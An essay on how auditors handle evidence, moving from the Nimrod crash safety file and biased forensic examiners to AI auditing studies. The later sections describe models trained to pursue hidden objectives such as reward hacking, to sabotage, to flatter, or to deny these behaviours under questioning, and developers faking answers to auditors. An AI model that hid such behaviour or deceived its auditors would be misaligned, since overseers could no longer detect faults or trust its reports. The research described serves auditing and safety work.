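BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The risk of fire from the duct that later ignited the fuel was in both categories. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team hadn't read the reports carefully, and it later classified the fire risk as "tolerable".

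In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. It also maintained that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

Even the finished parts of the file contained serious errors, which the Military Aviation Authority uses as a lesson for later authors.

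| Claim in the safety file | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

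People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected much of this. But the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing the file, and very few knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

### How a thick file protected its authors

Haddon-Cave's later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), listed a dozen faults common to military safety cases. He thought they were too long and repetitive, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". They also treated trivial hazards as thoroughly as catastrophic ones. The people responsible for the Nimrod file signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

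QinetiQ approved reports that its staff had not read, so information overload doesn't explain the approval. Several years of paperwork protected BAE because it looked like evidence that someone had done the analysis. Everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they had little reason to look for problems. Yet if the file had given the number of open hazards in one sentence, the adviser would have known not to sign.

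The review describes incompetence, complacency and cynicism, as well as BAE's silence about the open hazards, but it does not describe a plan to hide the fire risk in paperwork. A bulky file can therefore protect an interested party even if nobody made it bulky for that purpose.

One accident can't show how often this happens. The investigators also knew which hazard had probably killed the crew, so they could pick it out far more easily than a reviewer could have in 2004. A shorter file by the same people might have been just as wrong, since a false claim that fire protection exists takes only a line. To disprove that claim, someone had to look at the aircraft. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness to an earlier railway inquiry who complained that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground.

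Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter. He recommended a single concise document for each type of aircraft, maintained throughout its life and backed by one register of risks. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". In a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he called a safety case an aid to thinking, a description he credited to the judge Lord Cullen.

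In his report on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen suggested that a safety case need only name the methods used and state where to find the details, which would shorten the document without discarding the evidence. This also addresses a problem noted in *Safety Case Development*, that a large volume of low-level analysis can obscure the main argument. A reader can start with a short argument and a list of unresolved hazards, and then examine the records behind any doubtful point.

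The "home-grown" principle is harder to apply to an external audit. Haddon-Cave wanted operators and maintainers to write the file because they knew the aircraft and had the most to lose if it was unsafe. Developers of AI systems likewise know them best, which makes them useful authors of the file, but they also gain from a favourable verdict, so someone else has to check it.

### Suspicious silence and buried facts

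Economists have given a reason to expect companies to disclose even unfavourable facts. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold information about a product, and shows that buyers assume anything he withholds is unfavourable.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can show its true score or stay silent. If customers assume that silent developers score 50 on average, every developer above 50 does better by showing its score. Customers then realise that the silent developers score below 50, and assume an average of 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now have a reason to disclose too. This repeats until only the worst gain nothing by disclosing. On this theory, regulators would hardly need to force anyone to disclose.

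The argument holds only if customers know the score exists and notice that it is missing. A developer can avoid the suspicion a missing score would raise by disclosing bad results in a file that nobody has time to read.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a fault, which exactly one page of the developer's records would reveal. The developer hands over all 10,000 pages, but the auditor can read only 200, picked at random. If the fault exists, the auditor has a 2 per cent chance of finding that page. So if the 200 pages contain nothing alarming, the auditor's estimate should fall only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. An auditor who treats full disclosure as a sign of innocence will be much too reassured.

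An ideal auditor could treat an unsearchable file as a refusal to disclose, which would give developers a reason to make the file clear. Government agencies can't easily do this. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that American regulation encourages participants to submit too much information, and that Congress and the courts have failed to require any filtering. An agency that ignores a significant objection risks losing in court, so each submission creates work for its staff, however little effort the sender put in. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that rules meant to make decisions transparent give participants an incentive to overwhelm the agency with complex material, which makes the decisions obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

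The two accounts are compatible because Milgrom's buyer can refuse to buy, while Wagner's regulator has to deal with whatever it receives. External auditors could be in either position. An auditor who may withhold an opinion until the developer supplies an index and a list of unresolved problems can make sheer volume a disadvantage for the developer, but an auditor with a fixed deadline and a duty to report can't. The right to refuse also doesn't help if nobody uses it, as happened when QinetiQ approved the Nimrod file.

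### Fingerprint examiners who knew the story

Forensic examiners usually have little evidence to study, perhaps a single smudged print, but the police may also tell them about a confession or a suspect's record. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The psychologist Itiel Dror used this well-known mistake to test whether what experts are told about a case could change their minds about a print.

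Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints. A colleague told them, falsely, that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, and the researchers asked them to ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

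Dror and Charlton (2006) followed this with *Why experts make errors*, in which six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with a misleading story, such as a confession by the suspect. Four of the six examiners contradicted at least one of their earlier verdicts. Four of the 24 verdicts given with a story changed, but so did two of the 24 given without one.

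Examiners sometimes change their verdicts even without being told a story, so these results need to be compared with the usual rate of change. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of decisions by latent fingerprint examiners*, had 72 examiners judge the same pairs again after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their identifications and exclusions, and most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive. If each of the five examiners in Dror's first experiment had a one-in-ten chance of changing a verdict, four or more would do so in fewer than one in 2,000 such experiments. The second experiment is much weaker evidence, because if its six changes had fallen at random among the 48 verdicts, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that at least four fell on verdicts given with a story.

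DNA analysis can also require judgement when a sample mixes material from several people. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a sample from a gang rape case. The original analysts had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect as a contributor, knowing that another man had testified against him in a plea bargain. Seventeen analysts who did not know about the testimony then examined the same data. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts.

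The testimony may have influenced the original verdict, but the experiment can't show that it did. The 17 analysts worked at a different laboratory, whose methods may have differed, and the researchers did not give any of them the testimony for comparison. The disagreement among the 17 is stronger evidence of noise, because they all had the same data and none had the context.

Other researchers have found smaller or different effects. Hall and Player (2008), in *Will the introduction of an emotional context affect fingerprint analysis and decision-making?*, gave 70 examiners the same poor-quality print and described the crime as either a forgery or a murder. Many of those who read the crime report felt that it had affected their analysis, but the verdicts did not differ significantly between the two groups. The type of crime doesn't suggest whether a print matches, so it gave examiners less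 reason to favour one verdict than a confession would. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found that misleading context made experts more cautious and led them to fewer wrong verdicts, while novices were more likely to make the errors it suggested.

*Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019) covers 29 experiments on bias in forensic work. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of the 11 experiments that tested it. Like the earlier count of accounting studies, this count doesn't measure how large the effect was, and journals may have been less willing to publish experiments that found no effect.

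### Examining the trace first

Forensic scientists have proposed controlling the order in which examiners receive information, so that they can use relevant context without letting it shape their first reading. Krane and colleagues proposed "sequential unmasking" for DNA work in 2008. *Context management toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) extended it to other kinds of comparison under the name "linear sequential unmasking". A laboratory could apply it to a fingerprint as follows.

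1. A case manager reads the police file and separates what the examiner needs from what the examiner doesn't.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features, and records a judgement of its quality with a level of confidence.
3. The examiner receives the suspect's print, compares the two, and records a conclusion.
4. The case manager releases any further relevant information in an order fixed beforehand.
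5. The examiner logs every change to an earlier judgement with the reason for it, and leaves the original entry in place.

The suspect's print can also bias examiners, so they see it after the crime-scene print. After the Mayfield error, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that once FBI examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they began to reason backwards and find its features in the blurred print from Madrid.

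*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (Ulery and colleagues, 2015) measured how often examiners revise their first reading of a print. In the study, 170 examiners marked the features of a crime-scene print before and after seeing the comparison print. They had added or removed features in 90 per cent of the cases where they declared a match. The one false match in the experiment involved extreme changes, and the examiner had added almost all the supposedly matching features during the comparison.

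Revisions can be correct, since a clear print can help an examiner see which marks on a blurred one are real ridges. Most of the revisions in the experiment led to correct matches. But without a record of the first reading, a reviewer could not have distinguished the false match, which relied almost entirely on features the examiner added later, from one based on features seen at the start.

The evidence supports the parts of the procedure better than the whole. Experiments show that context can influence examiners and that examiners often revise their first reading, but the experiments don't measure how many errors a laboratory would avoid by adopting all five steps. Keeping a log also doesn't prevent an examiner from making an unjustified change.

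### When the missing context is relevant

Critics object that a case manager may hold back something the examiner needs. For example, a fingerprint examiner should know whether a print came from a flat window or a curved bottle, because the surface affects how the print distorts. People disagree more sharply about withholding information from pathologists, who have to decide how someone died as well as describe the body.

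For *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (2021), Dror, Melinek and colleagues gave 133 pathologists identical medical findings about a young child's death. Some read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, others that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. The first group was more likely to call the death a homicide. Many pathologists objected that the carer's identity is a legitimate part of a death investigation. The study changed the child's race and the carer together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

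A fact can also be relevant to the whole case but not to the examiner's part of it. Suppose a court starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a suspect is guilty. A confession is 20 times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent, and a matching print is 100 times more likely. Together they bring the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance of guilt. If the examiner has heard about the confession and lets it raise the strength of the match from 100 to 2,000, the court will count the confession twice. The odds will then be 40 to 1, and the chance of guilt will appear to be 98 per cent.

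The same mistake could happen in AI audits. If one auditor tests a model's safeguards and another reviews the developer's internal results, a regulator may treat their reports as separate evidence. But if the first auditor read the internal results before testing, those results may have influenced both reports.

Deciding what is relevant also requires judgement, and experienced audit managers in Norway disagreed about which facts were signs of fraud. Delaying information is therefore safer than withholding it permanently. An auditor could record a first assessment of a model's behaviour before reading the developer's explanation. But auditors need some documents at the start, because an auditor who doesn't know which tools a model can use may spend days testing the wrong ones.

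### Second judgements and separate scores

Forensic laboratories often ask a second examiner to verify a match. In the Mayfield case this check gave false reassurance, because the FBI's verifiers knew that a respected colleague had already declared a match. Cooper and Meterko found four experiments on the effect of knowing an earlier decision, and that knowledge influenced the conclusions in all four.

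A second examiner's judgement is more useful if they don't know the first examiner's. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues had 169 examiners each judge about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same person. No two examiners declared the same false match, so an independent second examiner could have exposed every one. A second examiner would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions.

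Second examiners would not have caught every wrong exclusion, because some prints are hard for everyone. If the examiners' errors had been unrelated, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded a match in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. As with averaging, a second judgement helps less when the judges share a source of error.

A single reviewer can also divide a large judgement into parts. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) recommends choosing the main criteria in advance, scoring each on its own evidence, and leaving the overall verdict until every criterion is scored. This makes it harder for a good impression on one criterion to raise the other scores. An auditor could separately score a model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and the developer's monitoring, and record the evidence for each score before discussing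 the verdict.

Much of the evidence for this comes from job interviews. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlated at 0.42 with later job performance, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviewers usually ask every candidate the same questions and also score the answers separately, so the difference can't all be due to separate scoring. Employers can also base their criteria on experience with many past hires, whereas an auditor looking for an unfamiliar fault has no comparable experience.

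Separate scores also have to be combined sensibly, because an average can hide a dangerous combination such as a strong capability with a weak safeguard. The Nimrod file already assessed hazards one by one, but the project team rated the fatal one "tolerable" on an inadequate basis. A second reviewer would have had to check that rating against the aircraft itself to catch the problem.

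## Teams and AI agents searching for a hidden fault

An AI auditor may have to find a fault that nobody has described, whereas fingerprint examiners know what question they have to answer and the Nimrod investigators knew that the aircraft had caught fire. Researchers test this skill with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a language model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

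### Four teams and a concealed objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it through an API. Goyal and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence about access.

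With only four teams, chance could easily have produced this pattern. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with queries alone. That team may also have been less skilled than the others. But the result fits another game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues report that queries alone were not enough in that game to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

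The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their results don't show which helped more. The training data also held unusually strong clues. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour they wanted, a method later used in AuditBench, so a team could find the fault described plainly by searching the data. Most real faults arise by accident, so the training data are unlikely to describe them.

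### Replaying the game with AI agents

A team can play an auditing game only once, because its members then know the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids these problems by giving the same game to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. The researchers could start any number of agents from the same point and compare results with and without a given tool.

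The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal values into a readable form. The data search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. In one successful run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did. Access to the weights and the training data may therefore both have helped the human teams succeed, although agents and people search differently.

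A single agent found the objective in only 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as Oskamp's judges seem to have held on to their first picture of a person. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. This gain is large, but smaller than one might expect if each agent independently had a 13 per cent chance. A group of just four such agents would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time, and a larger group would do better. Either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the pooling lost some correct findings.

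Anthropic built another agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once, and used it to assess the Claude 4 models. In tests it found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also gave human reviewers more to read, because it produced many potentially worrying transcripts that a person had to check.

These success rates may be too high, because the researchers developed the investigating agent on the same game they used to test it. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't. A tool may therefore be more or less useful to a human auditor than to an agent.

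### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach from one model to 56. They trained each from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are publicly available, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

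The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, two on sample conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first, many models admitted the behaviour when questioned, and those trained on documents did so about half the time. The researchers therefore trained all the models not to confess. One model in each pair received a milder form of this training, and the other a stronger form that explicitly penalised confessions.

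An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated all 56 target models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to make ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each target, so every success rate in the table below covers 896 investigations.

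Three of the tools elicit text that the target model might not write in an ordinary chat. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. Each tool also had a version in which a separate model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results.

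| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The summaries came from Petri, a program that tests models automatically. Steering adds numbers to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction, here towards honesty. Both tools gave the agent more information than chat alone but lowered its success rate. Differences of about a point mean little, because the 896 investigations cover only 14 behaviours, but the 13-point fall with honesty steering is much harder to attribute to chance.

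Honesty steering was one of five white-box tools, and their results depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the agent's success by 3 to 4 points compared with chat alone. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, nine of the twelve additional tools lowered success, and the best raised it by only 2.1 points. An auditor who doesn't know how a fault arose therefore can't rely on a tool's record with easier models.

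Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent with chat alone found this in one run out of 16. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, and in 14 with activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words. But no white-box tool helped it find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper revealed that behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

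### Good evidence without a better verdict

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They collected its outputs on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model to guess the planted behaviour from these alone. In another test, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not improve the agent's verdicts. The researchers call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap.

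Part of the gap arose because agents neglected good tools. Agents never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. They reliably found some behaviours when a helper wrote the prompts, but only about 15 per cent of the time when they had to write their own. They could draw the same kind of text from the target in both cases, so the difference came from how they searched.

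Other tools distracted the agents. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The effect on success varied by behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and summaries |
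|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Petri's standard tests mostly cover opportunities for sabotage. Similarly, a developer's own test report could help an external auditor with the risks it covers but take time away from those it leaves out, even if everything in it is true.

Honesty steering did harm in a different way, by producing false evidence. Steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agents spent their time investigating these confessions.

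Agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

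The model that judged individual outputs already knew the fault, and recognising these clues to a known fault is easier than using them to find an unknown one. This explains some of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help from well-designed tools.

### How far AuditBench bears on access

AuditBench gives developers little reason to refuse access to a model's internals. Three of its five white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoder, gave the agent a fixed report on 50 standard prompts. The agent could not choose new inputs and see how the activations changed, although it could steer the black-box tools with hints. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the agent's control over it. In an experiment by Minder and colleagues, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent that compared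 a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

The two sets of results don't conflict, because none of the 13 set-ups let the agent search the training data, which had been so useful in the game by Marks and colleagues. The successful black-box tools need more than ordinary access. AuditBench's chat-only set-up resembles what most programming interfaces offer, so an auditor who wants to use raw text completion or make the model write the user's messages would probably have to ask the developer for access. Text completion may also have succeeded partly because of how the experiment was set up, since it worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

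AuditBench's scoring rewards finding a fault and ignores false alarms, so an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones succeeds. A real auditor who reported nine imaginary faults would soon lose credibility. AuditBench also has no fault-free models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included them. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32. The task was easier than AuditBench's in one respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

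Sheshadri and colleagues later found an accidental fault in their own models. About 11 per cent of the examples in the stronger concealment training had taught the models to write the user's lines as well as their own, and the problem appeared in a fifth of the transcripts they scanned. They retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the figures given here come from the repeated experiments. An agent that had reported only this genuine fault would have failed under AuditBench's scoring.

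### Language models reading long files

The agents in these games had to decide what to look for. An auditor may also use a language model for the simpler job of reading a large file and giving an opinion on it. Researchers have studied this mainly in finance, where company reports are long and the outcome eventually becomes known.

Attila Balogh and Antoine Didisheim of the University of Melbourne, with two co-authors, tested how well language models forecast company earnings from corporate calls and predicted the market's reaction to company news. According to the ESSEC-Amundi Chair's *LLMs Limits in Finance* (2025), accuracy in both tasks rose and then fell as the models received more context. The University of Melbourne's *Supporting a more robust use of AI in finance* concludes that the amount of information given to a model matters. Hartmann and Weißenberger's review of accounting studies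 found a similar rise and fall for people as they received more information.

As with the financial auditors' files, a fall in accuracy could come from what the added text says or from its length. In a preliminary draft, *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) separated the two causes. They wrote a warning for each of 12 American companies, such as how close the company was to breaching the terms of a loan, and placed it in a condensed version of the company's annual report. They then lengthened the file from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal text unrelated to the company.

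At each length, they measured how far the warning moved the model's investment judgement from its average when one of five neutral paragraphs replaced the warning. They separately asked the model what information the file contained about the risk.

| Model | Share of the warning's effect left at 128,000 tokens | Finding the warning when asked, at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | About 12% | Correct for 12 of 12 companies |
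| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18% | Correct for 7 of 12 companies |
| Qwen3.8-max | 52% | Nearly as complete as in the short file |

The small Qwen model could state the warning correctly in the longest file, but the warning affected its verdict no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. An auditor who tested the model by asking for facts from the file would have trusted it too much. AuditBench shows a similar gap, but its agents also had to interpret the evidence.

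More capable models kept more of the warning's effect. A larger version with 27 billion parameters kept about a third, and the effect stayed significant at every length. For Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, the effect fell by about half, but this fall could be due to chance (p = 0.199). Liu and Liu did not test the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might lose less of the effect.

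They also wrote seven versions of each warning, from almost harmless to near-bankruptcy. The small model's judgements of the mildest and most severe versions differed by 23 percentage points in the short file but by only 4 in the longest. The model still picked the worse of two warnings 79 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent. Irrelevant papers had also narrowed the gap between Perry's ratings of risky and safe clients, though by much less.

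The warning made one version of the small model more likely to recommend selling if the unrelated text came after the company's material, and less likely if it came before. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this. Two auditors who gave this model the same documents in different orders could get different advice.

Liu and Liu also removed real warnings from 20 complete annual reports, to check that their invented warnings had not caused the results. The 27-billion-parameter model's judgement did not change, although it could find the warning in all 20 reports when asked. In short excerpts, removing the same passages changed its judgement by an average of 3.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant. A full report may contain good reasons to discount a warning, so this test can't separate the effect of length from that of content as cleanly as the main experiment did.

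Irrelevant material can also affect a model's decisions while barely changing its stated beliefs. In Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky investment after seeing images that had no bearing on the returns. Cheerful images made them choose the risky investment 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed how likely they said it was to be a good one.

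Models can still fail to find facts in long files, too. *TrackMem* (2026) describes an older test in which GPT-4o had to identify companies in financial news. Its score fell from 0.99 with 4,000 tokens to 0.40 with 128,000. Newer models found named facts much more reliably in Liu and Liu's tests, but models still have trouble with harder tasks. *DEEPCHART* (2026) tested eight models on extracting data for charts. Adding some text around the relevant tables made little difference, but with full annual reports the average extraction score fell from 0.385 to 0.167.

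### Changing how the model reads

Liu and Liu tried several remedies that left the file intact. Giving the model more time to reason did not restore the warning's influence. Summarising the file in sections and judging from the summaries was worse, because the summaries left out the warning even when the file was short. Repeating the warning word for word near the end also had little effect. A structured restatement of the relevant facts just before the model gave its judgement, with the full file still available, worked. In the longest file, the warning then changed the small model's judgement by 8.5 percentage points, in the expected direction for all 12 companies.

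That is more than twice the warning's 3.2-point effect in the short file. The experiment has no correct figure for how much a warning should count, so the restatement may have made the model overweight it. Restating facts also gives power to whoever chooses them. A developer who supplied the list could direct the model's attention to minor problems, and an auditor can list only the risks they already know to ask about.

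Liu and Liu recommend testing a model by changing an important fact and checking whether its judgement changes appropriately. Before relying on a model to read a developer's records, an auditor could add a serious invented fault to a copy of those records and check whether the model's verdict gets worse.

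## Detectors given varying access, data and computing power

Unlike AuditBench, the study by Goyal and colleagues varied access separately from the data and computing power an auditor also needs. The researchers used a probe, a small statistical model trained to detect a property of another model, instead of a human auditor. Probes take little computing power to train, so the researchers could repeat the same audit thousands of times and change one resource at a time.

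### Combinations that work equally well

The method starts with an audit question and a way to score the answer. A researcher chooses several amounts of each resource and trains a separate probe for every combination.

Access increases from the model's outputs to its raw scores and then to its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The probe gets the layer nearest the output first. Data means the number of queries to the model or, for language models, the number of transcripts. Computing power means the probe's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

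In lie detection, the largest of the three tasks, the researchers tried 280 combinations on each of four language models. They ran each combination 64 times per model, for a total of 71,680 runs, because results vary with the examples drawn and the probe's random starting point.

The researchers then draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. Suppose an auditor who has 50 queries and can see the model's internals is as accurate as one who has 400 queries and sees only the outputs. Both are on the same curve, so at that level of accuracy 350 extra queries can make up for not seeing the internals. If no number of queries would make the second auditor as accurate as the first, more data can't replace access to the internals.

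A working auditor can't use this method on a developer's system, because it requires every level of access and the correct answers. Goyal and colleagues intend it for researchers, who can look for general patterns in advance. A better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources, so each score is a minimum.

### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, measured as the gap between their shares of yes answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models that answered yes or no based on five inputs, including the person's group, and made some models fairer than others. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses.

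With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

One would expect this, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If half of each group gets a yes, an auditor who asks about two people from each group will estimate the gap with a standard error of 50 percentage points. Asking about 50 people from each group reduces the error to 10 points, but looking inside the model doesn't add people to the sample.

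The benefit of larger probes is harder to interpret. With 100 queries, the probe in the main design took 5,450 numbers as input, and the smallest probes had to pass them through layers one unit wide. An auditor could make a rough estimate by simple subtraction, without a probe, so this result may reflect the probe's design more than the computing power auditors need.

A practising auditor of algorithms makes a similar case for data in mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024). The auditor recommends using all available historical data to see how a system treated actual people, and argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where. However, historical records usually come from the company, whereas the probes' queries came from the researchers. Zaccour and colleagues found that the form in which a company releases its records can ruin even this simple estimate.

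### Catching a swapped answer

In the second task, the auditor asks how the model responds to one input, and a cheating developer reports its response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small models and used the probe to judge whether each reported response was genuine.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

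Probes given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69. More data helped only probes given more than the answer, and only up to about 100 queries per model.

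The value of access depended on how carefully the developer cheated. The researchers chose a substitute that resembled the real input but received the opposite answer with about the same confidence. When they used substitutes without matching the confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. An auditor doesn't know beforehand which kind of cheating to expect.

The training procedure also favoured greater access. The researchers kept the earlier probe unless a new layer improved its results on a separate set of examples, so extra access was unlikely to make the probe worse.

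An auditor who has the model's weights would not need a probe for this task, because they could run the input themselves and compare the answers. The experiment applies to auditors who rely on the developer for every response, and it assumes that the developer passes on the real activations from the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues argue that several layers of activations would be harder to fake than an answer, but they did not test a developer who tries to fake them.

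### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used larger and more realistic models, versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A system prompt, which the user doesn't see, instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The user then asked whether a statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it would normally get right. The probe read the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

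The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe could read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Averaged over all amounts of data, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, which weights and adds the inputs, did about as well as the best probes.

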